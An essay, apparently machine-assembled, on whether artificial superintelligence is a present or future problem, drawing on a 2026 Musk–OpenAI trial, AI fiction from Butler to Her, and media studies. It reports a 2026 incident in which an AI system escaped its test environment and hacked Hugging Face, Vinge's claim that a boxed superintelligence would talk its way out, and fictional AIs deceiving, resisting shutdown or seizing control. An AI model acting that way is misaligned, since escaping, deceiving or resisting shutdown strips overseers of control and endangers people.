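# Science fiction and whether artificial superintelligence is a future or a present problem

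## The question and its terms

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Science fiction writers imagined such machines decades before working chatbots existed. Their work includes destroyer stories, in which the machine wipes out or enslaves humanity, and saviour stories, in which it rescues or perfects humanity. Politicians, company heads and journalists now invoke these stories when they talk about real AI systems. People who study this habit disagree about whether it helps anyone judge the risks, and much of their disagreement is about whether superintelligence is a future or a present problem.

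A trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 featured both the stories and the confusion about time. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit. On 28 April, his first day on the stand, he told the jury that AI could kill everyone and, as Roytburg (2026) reported, named *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. In *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war, and its machines fight the surviving humans. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quoted him as saying, "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome."

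Two days later the *Terminator* films came up again, while the lawyers argued about how much the jury should hear about AI's dangers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut the argument short, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," though she allowed that a federal court might hold such a trial "one day" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). When Musk's lawyer insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she replied, "I believe that you believe that," according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

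She was ruling on relevance in a case about breach of charitable trust, not on the risk itself. People in the courtroom gave very different dates for the danger. The judge spoke of "one day". Musk testified that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers had brought in as an expert, listed harms that AI already causes.

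### Superintelligence, generative AI and two kinds of danger

Most definitions of superintelligence depend on breadth of ability. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), a sceptical commentary, describes a "sci-fi-esque" AI that would surpass people across "virtually all domains". A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition does not require consciousness, hatred of people or a metal body, though films have taught audiences to expect all three, so a program in a data centre with no inner life could qualify.

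People use the related term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely. Musk told the court that it means AI "as smart as any human". ABC News described it as AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, which is an easier test to pass. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still give different dates for AGI. Superintelligence means AI more capable than either definition requires.

Generative AI, the kind of AI most people have encountered, includes chatbots, image generators and similar systems that produce text, pictures, code or actions after training on large amounts of data. When National Geographic asked Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, whether these systems are a step towards the machines of science fiction, she answered, "That is the big debate."

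Near-term harms are the damage that AI already does or soon could do, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. In Oakland, Russell listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that draw some chatbot users into psychosis. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI that left people alive but permanently under its rule would count.

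Writers usually contrast "near-term" risks with "existential" ones, although "near-term" describes timing and "existential" describes severity. Someone who expects superintelligence next year, as Musk says he does, thinks that an existential risk is near-term. Anyone who takes "existential" to mean "far off" has already assumed, probably without noticing, that superintelligence won't arrive soon.

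### Three meanings of "future or present"

The question of whether superintelligence is a future or a present problem can mean at least three things, and people often answer one while arguing about another.

The question can be about when a superintelligent AI will exist. "Never" and Musk's "next year" are both answers to it.

The question can also be whether superintelligence is partly present. An AI could gain superhuman abilities one at a time, and some dangers could arise before it had them all. An AI that could break into computer networks despite the best human defenders would be dangerous even if it could not write a decent novel. By late 2026, AI systems had matched or passed skilled people in many fields, so saying that superintelligence does not exist yet no longer implies that none of its abilities do.

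The question can also be about when people must start to act. Suppose engineers find that a dam will fail in ten years and that the repair takes eight. Although the failure is ten years away, the problem is already present, because work has to begin within two years and somebody has to find the money and the builders before then. The longest anyone can wait is the time left minus the time the repair needs. If the repair took twelve years, the work would already be two years late, even though the dam was still standing.

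Not knowing the date makes this worse. Suppose the dam is equally likely to fail at any moment in the next twenty years. The average is still ten years, but waiting two years is no longer harmless. The work takes eight years, so if it starts today, it has a 60% chance of finishing in time. If it starts in two years, the chance is 50%. Each year of delay, including the first, lowers the chance by five percentage points.

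Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people should take AGI seriously now, even if it comes much later than the heads of AI companies expect. If there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030, he said, "we'd put some time into planning for it". He said the obstacle is that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction.

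The dam is an easier problem than superintelligence because engineers know how to mend a dam and roughly how long it takes. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence that would "solve alignment", meaning make its aims match what people intend. If nobody knows how long that will take, it could easily take longer than the time left. People who start early may also spend years on safeguards for a design that nobody ends up building. The dam already stands, but people could decide not to build a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that same month to ban it permanently (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

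In the post that TheWrap quoted, Hubinger answers separate questions about present and future AI. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. These views are compatible because the low estimate covers only present models.

The US Senate had this kind of argument on 16 September 2026. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency "kill switch". The headline of Lower (2026), *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, refers to the film *The Terminator*. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the bill and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. *Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over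 superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The next day Paul told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the floor (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The two men could have agreed about whether and when superintelligence will come and still disagreed about the bill, because Kennedy was worried about acting too late and Paul about
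 choosing the wrong remedy.

People tend to conflate these questions when they invoke a film title. In September 2026, a user of the social network X wrote that *Terminator* was no longer science fiction but a documentary series. In *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, Golding reports that remark alongside a reply from academics that killer robots are still fiction but that AI already does serious damage of other kinds. The academics may well be right about the robots, but that does not settle whether anyone should be preparing now for something worse than today's systems.

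### Strong and weak AI narratives

The division between hypothetical and real machines does not match the division between fiction and journalism. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, offer a framework that explains why. They start from the distinction between strong and weak AI, which the philosopher John Searle proposed in 1980. In their version, strong AI would reproduce all human intellectual functions, while weak AI carries out tasks within one domain, such as playing chess or recognising faces. They extend this distinction from machines to the accounts people give of AI.

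A strong AI narrative is an account, fictional or not, of AI with humanlike or superhuman faculties. A weak AI narrative is an account, again fictional or not, of how existing AI systems work and what they do to people. "Weak" is no judgement on the story or on the technology's effects, which the three scholars think are enormous. The line between strong and weak runs across the line between fiction and non-fiction, so that all four combinations occur:

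| | Strong AI narrative | Weak AI narrative |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiction** | *The Terminator* | *Kimi*; many episodes of *Black Mirror* |
| **Non-fiction** | News reports of a sentient chatbot | The European Union's AI Act, with its list of high-risk uses |

Steven Soderbergh's 2022 film *Kimi* is a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, set in the present or very close to it. Many episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* likewise follow the consequences of chatbots or AI weapons that exist or nearly exist. Bory and colleagues' best example of a strong narrative outside fiction is LaMDA, a Google language model. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer, was testing it for hateful or discriminatory output when he became convinced that it was sentient. He told colleagues, then the *Washington Post*. Google denied the claim and fired him, and by then news media everywhere were debating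 whether a chatbot had come to life.

Lemoine did not think LaMDA was superintelligent. He compared it to a child of seven or eight who happens to know physics. So "strong AI narrative" is a wider category than "story about superintelligence", because it includes stories about conscious machines with modest abilities as well as brilliant ones. Evidence about the effects of one kind of story may be of little use in judging the effects of the other.

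Bory and colleagues want public debate to centre on weak narratives, though they accept that nobody can rule out the strong scenarios. They worry that fear of losing control to a future machine draws public attention away from discrimination, fake images and copyright. This is a version of what others call the distraction hypothesis, which experimenters have since tested.

The framework becomes harder to apply as AI systems improve. In 2024 the three scholars wrote that all existing AI systems were domain-specific and that strong AI was hypothetical, material only for science fiction. Even then, language was an odd sort of narrow domain, since people practise law, medicine and programming in it. But as long as the claim held, a reader could sort an account either by the faculties it gives the AI or by whether that AI exists, and get the same result. Once existing systems do expert work in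 many fields, the two tests give different results. A sober description of what such a system did last week is weak by the test of existence and at least partly strong by the test of faculties.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. Fortune (2026) compared the incident to *The Terminator* and reported a new nickname for the date, "Skynet Day". Five years earlier, a plot about an AI that escapes its testers and hacks another company would have counted as a strong narrative, but by 2026 it described something an existing product had done. The reference to Skynet, a machine that sets out to destroy humanity, was still a strong narrative.

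Bory and colleagues say that their boundaries are not "rigid and fixed", by which they mean that one account can swing between the two visions, as Lemoine's did. They do not consider that the boundary itself can move, and they list helping to separate fiction from reality among the framework's advantages. The framework can still do that if its users keep the two tests separate and date every claim about what exists. Their warning about humanlike machines also still holds, because a chess program wins by calculations quite unlike a human player's thinking, and a much broader system could be just as unlike a human.

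### What each kind of evidence can establish

The stories are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone can look up the year in which a novelist or screenwriter has the machine wake and what it does next. But a writer may pick the year to suit the plot, and we can't learn from a script what its audience took away. Public records (news reports, speeches, hearings and court testimony) show who named which film and for what purpose, but seldom whether naming it had the intended effect. For example, Musk said "Terminator" to nine jurors, but we don't know how the word affected them.

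Surveys can measure how common a belief is and whether people who watch a lot of science fiction hold it more often. They are bad at showing which came first, since people who already worry about AI may seek out films about it. Interviews are the best way to learn how a film figures in someone's thinking, because people give their reasons in their own words. But a few dozen interviews cannot give a percentage for a country, and most of us are bad at identifying where our opinions came from. Experiments can test for cause, because if researchers randomly assign people to read one story or another, any later difference between the groups is probably due to the stories. However, a few minutes of reading is a poor approximation of forty years of films.

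Philosophical argument can settle whether a way of reasoning is sound, such as believing a prediction because a film made it vivid or rejecting one because it resembles a film. It cannot establish how likely a prediction is to be true. Selection bias is a problem for comparing old stories with later events, though that method looks more promising. Writers have produced so many stories about AI that some were bound to come close, and people are more likely to remember those, or famous examples such as Skynet, than the stories that missed.

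The newest evidence comes from experiments on AI models rather than human audiences. Researchers train models on stories about AI and then test how the models behave. These experiments can show that the stories change how a model behaves, at least for the models and training the researchers used, but they do not show how the same stories affect people.

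## When science fiction says superintelligence arrives

The oldest stories about intelligent machines take place in the past. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants that can think and speak. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) retells the legend of Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured in medieval Europe to have made a bronze head that could answer any question, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Nobody in these tales expects the machines to become more intelligent. Before stories could place the threat from machines in the future, someone had to suppose that machines would keep improving. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, got that idea from Charles Darwin's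 theory of evolution, published in 1859.

### Takeover by daily dependence

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper the *Press* printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, a farmer who later became a novelist. Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people breed for usefulness, and predicts that "in the course of ages" the machines will outclass their breeders. He expects them to be kind masters, keeping people as people keep dogs and cattle, because they will need someone to feed them, repair them and build new machines. That need would end if machines learned to reproduce by themselves, which Butler thinks human ingenuity may one day make possible.

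Butler places the rule of the machines ages away, but he thinks that servitude to them has already begun. He writes that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and he calls for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler was at least half joking (he regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems remote), but he offers a real test of whether a takeover has begun, which is whether people could still do without the machines, regardless of how clever the machines are. Wheat also meets this test, since people could not have given it up at any time in the last few thousand years, so the test detects dependence but can't distinguish a tool from a master.

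Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator finds a country that has abolished machinery, and its people jail him after they discover his watch. They had been persuaded by a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, whose writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, though he fears "none of the existing machines". He wants people to stop that change "while we can still check it", even if they must destroy machines that he admits are harmless. He therefore dates the problem by the last chance to act, which comes before the machines are dangerous. The Erewhonians took his advice and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

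E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" follows human dependence on a machine to its end. People live alone in underground cells, talk to each other through screens and worship the manual of the Machine that feeds them. Forster gives no year for the story and no moment when the Machine took over. The Machine seems to have no goals, and it gradually wears out. The music gets worse and the bathwater starts to smell, and people complain at first, then get used to it. When the Machine stops, they die. It is not a superintelligence, since it never outthinks anyone, but people lost their last chance to save themselves long before it stopped, when nobody was left who understood the whole system.

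Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave makes a milder version of the point about Google Maps in the university's *Always on my mind*: "With every tech advance, we gain both power and dependence." He doubts that computers will become more intelligent than people at a single moment, because they are already better at many things.

### Servants who end up in charge

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people, made of living matter in an island factory. The general manager promises that they will abolish work and poverty. Ten years later, governments have bought robots as soldiers, people have almost stopped having children, and the robots revolt. They kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The revolt is sudden, but people had come to depend on robots over a decade. While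 the directors wait to die, the firm's commercial head says that nobody on the island was really in control, because the whole world wanted robots and the factory followed the orders.

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) take over without revolting, by following their one rule, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Underhill, who sells ordinary household robots in a small town, discovers that a new shop is selling far better ones. The new machines soon run everything. They forbid driving, carpentry and anything else that might hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The townspeople first encounter the problem when the shop opens, but by then they have little chance of stopping it. The decision that mattered came years earlier on another planet, when the inventor built the machines after a terrible war and made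 sure that nobody could ever change their rule.

Isaac Asimov imagined much the same loss of control and found it hopeful. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when four Machines advise on the world's economy. The head of the world government notices small errors in their work and asks Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, to explain them. She concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence. They must prevent harm to humanity, and they judge that humanity would be worse off without them. Nobody can say when they took charge. The head of government is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because the Machines will end war and famine.

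Most saviour stories begin after the danger has passed. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he began publishing in 1987, follow a rich and peaceful interstellar civilisation under the care of vast AIs called Minds. The Royal Society calls the novels the most sustained attempt in fiction to imagine benevolent government by AI. The Culture is already thousands of years old in the novels, so Banks never has to show how its people got from building the Minds to trusting them. It also already exists in 1977, when one of its ships visits Earth in the novella *The State of the Art* and decides to leave it alone.

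### The moment of waking

Stories in which the machine takes over on a particular day became prominent during the Cold War, when a government could destroy the world within hours. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a communication link with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then rules the world and keeps the peace, as it was built to do.

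People lose control of Colossus because its builders made it impossible to switch off, which has little to do with its intelligence. They did this because an enemy could sabotage any defence that its owners could disable. Like Williamson's inventor, they deliberately gave up their last chance to intervene, for what seemed a good reason, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has been running since January 1992 with no recorded mistakes when it murders most of the crew in 2001, although it is often remembered as a machine that wakes and kills. Arthur C. Clarke explains in the accompanying novel that HAL's orders conflicted, because it had to work openly with the crew while hiding the mission's purpose from them. When the crew talked of disconnecting it, it defended itself. The surviving astronaut still disconnects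 it by hand. Clarke and Kubrick set the failure a generation after the film's release, but it is caused by a bad instruction to a working system, which does not require superintelligence.

In James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August 1997. The US military put the system in charge of its strategic defences earlier that month, and it has been learning at a geometric rate since. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack.

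Later films moved the nuclear war to 2004 (*Terminator 3*, 2003) and then to 2017 (*Terminator Genisys*, 2015). Each date was at most six years after the release of the film that announced it, so each film presented the danger as close, and each date has since passed.

*Terminator 2* is mostly set in 1995, two years before Skynet becomes self-aware. The heroes know the date and spend the film trying to destroy the research that will lead to Skynet, and they persuade the chief engineer to help. The film is a poor example of superintelligence as a distant fantasy, because its characters treat a machine that does not yet exist as an urgent problem. They know that if they wait until it becomes self-aware, they will be too late.

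### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, took the sudden arrival of superintelligence from fiction and presented it as a forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In December 2026, four years of that range remained. Later scenario forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, also give dates.

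Vinge's argument starts with computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. If the trend continued, machines would match the human brain's raw power, and clever enough software would then make them as intelligent as people. Machines a little more intelligent than people would soon follow. Since designing machines is intellectual work, they would design better ones, which would design better ones still, each time faster. Vinge took this last step from I. J. Good, a British statistician who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called the result the singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought the process might take a month or two, or perhaps a day or two, and might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

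Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, which few storytellers do. Estimates of the brain's power differed enormously, and by the highest, the computers of 1993 were too weak by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, the hardware trend would flatten in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". But the weakest step in his argument is from hardware to software, and he expected the software to take many false starts.

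He was pessimistic about preventing superintelligence, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He also didn't expect people to keep a superhuman machine locked up, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk its way out. He did think that people could influence how superintelligence began, as a small push can direct an avalanche, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear.

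Vinge thought science fiction writers had felt the problem first. They used to set godlike minds millions of years in the future. By the 1980s, he wrote, those who extrapolated carefully ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because characters far more intelligent than themselves now seemed due within decades and they could not write about them convincingly. This gives writers a practical reason to choose certain dates. A novelist can end the story when superintelligence arrives, or remove the machines before it begins. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a religious revolt outlawed thinking machines thousands of years before the story. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented regions of the galaxy where the laws of nature prevent superintelligence. The year in which a fictional AI arrives may therefore depend more on what the writer can portray than on what the writer expects.

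### Stories set in the present

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), superintelligence arrives as a consumer product. A lonely man in a slightly futuristic Los Angeles buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Over the following months she outgrows him. She admits that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them, and eventually all the operating systems leave for somewhere humans can't follow. They neither save humanity nor destroy it, and nobody fights them. Most of the characters talk to these systems without noticing that superintelligence has arrived.

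Several recent productions bring the danger into the present. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity has already filled the internet with lies and is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) begins with a man from a ruined future who walks into a Los Angeles diner and recruits customers to stop the AI that caused the ruin. In "Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*, the arrival is both slow and sudden. A games journalist starts raising a colony of digital creatures in 1994 and spends forty years buying them better hardware. In 2034 they reach everybody's phone at once.

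For five of the works, the choices about time look like this:

| Work | When the problem begins | Onset | Who built the machine | Its motive | Could people still act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) | The author's own day | Gradual | Everyone, one device at a time | None yet | Butler demands it, but suspects it is too late |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Before 2052, unnoticed | Gradual | A robot company | To protect humanity | No, and Calvin is content |
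| *Colossus* (1966) | During the Cold War | Sudden | The US government | To prevent war | Only before switching it on |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | August 1997 | Sudden | A defence contractor | Self-defence | Yes, in 1995 |
| *Her* (2013) | The near future | Gradual, over months | A software company | Curiosity | Nobody tries |

In these five works, the machines with missiles take over suddenly and the others slowly. That makes sense, because a computer that commands nuclear weapons can change the world in minutes, while one that gives advice or sells companionship has to wait until people rely on it. Five works chosen by hand cannot establish a rule, and Williamson's household robots would be an exception, since they conquer a town very quickly without missiles.

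### Why drama favours a waking

A gradual takeover is difficult to film. In Butler's version, human servitude grows a little every day, so there is no single event to build a scene around. A sudden awakening gives the screenwriter a before and an after, and usually a countdown. It also keeps the characters innocent. In Terminator 2, nobody has done anything unforgivable before Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m., and afterwards everyone knows who the enemy is.

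The enemy is usually a single machine, for similar reasons. An audience can follow one opponent, and one opponent may have an off switch, which gives the hero a goal for the ending. In Čapek's play the blame falls on customers all over the world, and no hero could stop them all. A motive such as fear or hatred lets the machine and the hero argue. Real software can do damage because somebody specified its task carelessly, but a careless specification is hard to dramatize.

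The Royal Society's report adds that film and television need characters with bodies, because actors have to play them. Skynet is a computer network with no body, so Cameron represented it with a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Stories also thrive on conflict, so a perfect world is dull to watch. This may explain why Banks so often set his plots at the Culture's borders, where things still go wrong. For financial reasons, studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, as the director Lana Wachowski complained, and *Terminator* has had five sequels.

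None of this rules out a sudden arrival, which Vinge argued for in nonfiction. But writers would choose a sudden awakening whether or not it was likely, so the number of films that have one is not evidence that a real superintelligence would arrive that way. For the same reason, these films are not evidence that it would hate people or have a metal skeleton.

### Stories about the author's own time

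Many critics think that stories about AI have always been about the writer's own time rather than the future, with machines taking one side of a current conflict. *R.U.R.* fits this view well, since Čapek's robots are unpaid labourers who rise against their owners. *Colossus* appeared four years after the Cuban missile crisis. The Royal Society's report suggests that the fear of rule by a superior intelligence may echo colonial history, in which one group justified dominating others by claiming to be more intelligent.

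Two science fiction writers have applied this reading to superintelligence itself. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine behaved just like a technology company that pursues growth and ignores the consequences. In his view, Silicon Valley's leaders tried to imagine a superintelligence and came up with unrestrained capitalism because they found it hard to picture anything else. He pointed out that companies, like the strawberry machine, lack insight, which is the ability to step back and ask whether a goal makes sense.

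Charles Stross went further in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig the same month. He described corporations as very old and very slow AIs, because they are artificial, pursue their own goals, and replace their human parts as those wear out. If Stross is right, people have been in the kind of servitude to machines that Butler described for centuries, and the problem doesn't depend on a machine waking up.

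Chiang and Stross explain well why fictional machines want what they want, but a corporation is a poor model for what the machines can do. A company can decide only as fast as its people can meet. It also needs employees, who can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Butler saw the importance of this in 1863, when he argued that the machines would treat people well for as long as they needed them. An AI that could do all the work of a company's staff would no longer be under that restraint. This loss of human leverage makes Vinge's forecast frightening, far more than bad motives do.

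The reading also fits some authors better than others. It fits less well for Vinge, who was making a prediction about the world and gave dates for it, and for Kubrick, who consulted I. J. Good while making *2001*. A story about the present may still be right about the future, since someone writing about slavery can notice something true about any powerful being that people force to work. And if companies pursue goals that nobody inside them would choose, that is a reason to worry about the AI they build.

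### Attempts to count

Ten well-known titles can be chosen to support almost any argument, so some researchers have tried to use larger samples. The Royal Society's report is the least systematic of these attempts. The Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 and gathered the views of more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and officials. The workshops covered only the English-speaking West, and their conclusion was that popular stories run to extremes of hope or fear and focus either on a tiny part of AI research or on things "decades if not centuries away". That was a reasonable expert opinion in 2018, but it depends on a forecast as much as on the stories, and AI has since advanced much faster than "centuries" suggests. One piece of evidence from the workshops was quantitative. A search of more than 100,000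 film subtitles found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI.

Control is also central to the typology that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew from 300 fictional and nonfictional works in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity in the process.
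- They hope for a life without work and fear becoming useless.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that they will no longer need each other.
- They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will turn on them.

In a lecture, Dihal explained that the hopes and fears come in pairs because a machine needs humanlike abilities to fulfil the hopes, and those abilities also give it the autonomy to refuse.

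The typology contains no dates, but many plots begin with the hope in a pair and end with the fear. Williamson's townspeople get a life without work and then find they have nothing to do. The American government in *Colossus* wants power over its rival and then faces an uprising. In one paragraph of his essay, Vinge imagines people who live for thousands of years, then wonders what fellow-feeling such a mind could have for the person it used to be. If the hope usually comes first, a society could be well into one of these plots while everyone in it still thought things were going well.

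Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, came closest to a measurement. Seven Japanese specialists (six critics and one writer) helped them choose 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They recorded 20 facts about each AI and turned nine of them into scores from 0 to 1, including its friendliness to people, range of abilities, consciousness and connection to networks. Two experts scored the AIs and agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). A program then grouped AIs with similar scores.

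The AIs fall into four groups. The largest, with 46 AIs, consists of humanlike characters such as Astro Boy. Another 26 are "buddies", such as HAL, that work alongside people but look nothing like them, and 18 are simple-minded machines. The last 25 are "infrastructure", networked systems with a wide range of abilities that run buildings, cities or defences. This group includes Skynet and most of the machines that resemble a superintelligence. No infrastructure AI dates from before 1946. They make up 11 of the works after 1995, which is 38% of that period's total according to the study's table, or 30% according to its text. Writers seem to have moved from artificial servants to artificial systems as real computers spread and became connected.

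Most of the AIs in this sample are friendly, although destroyers may dominate discussion of AI in fiction. Friendliness averages 0.82 in the infrastructure group and 0.84 in the humanlike group. The average across all four groups, weighted by size, is about 0.73.

This may not hold for science fiction in general, because the experts looked for variety and influence, so the sample can't show what is typical. It contains 93 novels and only seven films, although the works politicians quote are films. Satoshi Hase, one of the researchers, wrote *Beatless*, a novel they single out as a key work for thinking about future AI. Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database instead of using a panel of experts, and found 113 films about AI. Osawa and colleagues recorded when each work came out but not when its story takes place, so even their detailed coding doesn't show how far in the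 future writers usually place the machines.

The sample's one unusual strength is that 55 of the works are Japanese and 52 American. The Royal Society's report had contrasted the two traditions from a handful of examples. It suggested that fictional AIs in Japan are more often friends or tools than slaves, and that while British newspapers illustrate AI with the Terminator, the Japanese think of Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Both characters travel back from the future, the first Terminator to prevent a boy's birth and Doraemon, from the twenty-second century, to help a boy who is doing badly at school.

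Other Japanese works don't fit the contrast neatly. Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970) is about an AI made of telephone networks that recommends things to people and rates them, which is closer to Forster than to Doraemon. Osawa and colleagues had samples of almost equal size and could have tested whether Japanese AIs are friendlier than American ones, but they reported no comparison by country.

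## Science fiction in news coverage, politics and company statements

The Royal Society was reporting an impression when it remarked that British newspapers illustrate AI with the Terminator. Other researchers have counted what journalists write about AI, and their figures are less dramatic. Films and novels also appear in government and company records, often with confident claims about their effects. It is easy to document that a president watched a film, but much harder to show that he would have acted differently without it.

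### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the more than three million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and collected over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers rated each paragraph's optimism about AI and marked which of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed.

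Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Articles about AI became rarer after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and multiplied from late 2009. Complaints that AI was failing to make progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of people losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

That fear was still rare. Workers marked it only 231 times in thirty years, in under 3% of the paragraphs, even though Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers chose it. When the researchers checked the labels this rule produced for another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth were wrong.

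The count can't show whether films caused the fear, because Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control partly by films. Their examples are Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a robot that manipulates its way out of a research facility. In the newspaper's subject keywords, "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2* and well before the fear became common. The later surge in AI coverage followed progress in neural networks and a front-page story about scientists who had met to discuss AI's dangers. News about real AI therefore looks like a better explanation than the films, although timing alone can't prove it.

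### How much of the news is about extinction

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It found that coverage surged after the launch and became more cautious, even alarmist. A critical commentary in Freethink, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, cites two lurid examples, a *TIME* cover of June 2023 that read "The End of Humanity" and a headline about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator".

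It had not. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that appeared in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the harms and risks in each, and 16,312 articles contained at least one. An article could count in several categories:

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
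|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic or violent content) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental (energy, water, mining) | 1.9% |

Societal risks appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential risks. Roughly 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, under 3% of the 42,853 collected. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa.

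These figures are rough. GPT-4o clearly misclassified about 15% of a test sample, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They also gave a magazine's cover story the same weight as a passing mention. But the errors would have to lean heavily in one direction to reverse a seven-to-one ratio.

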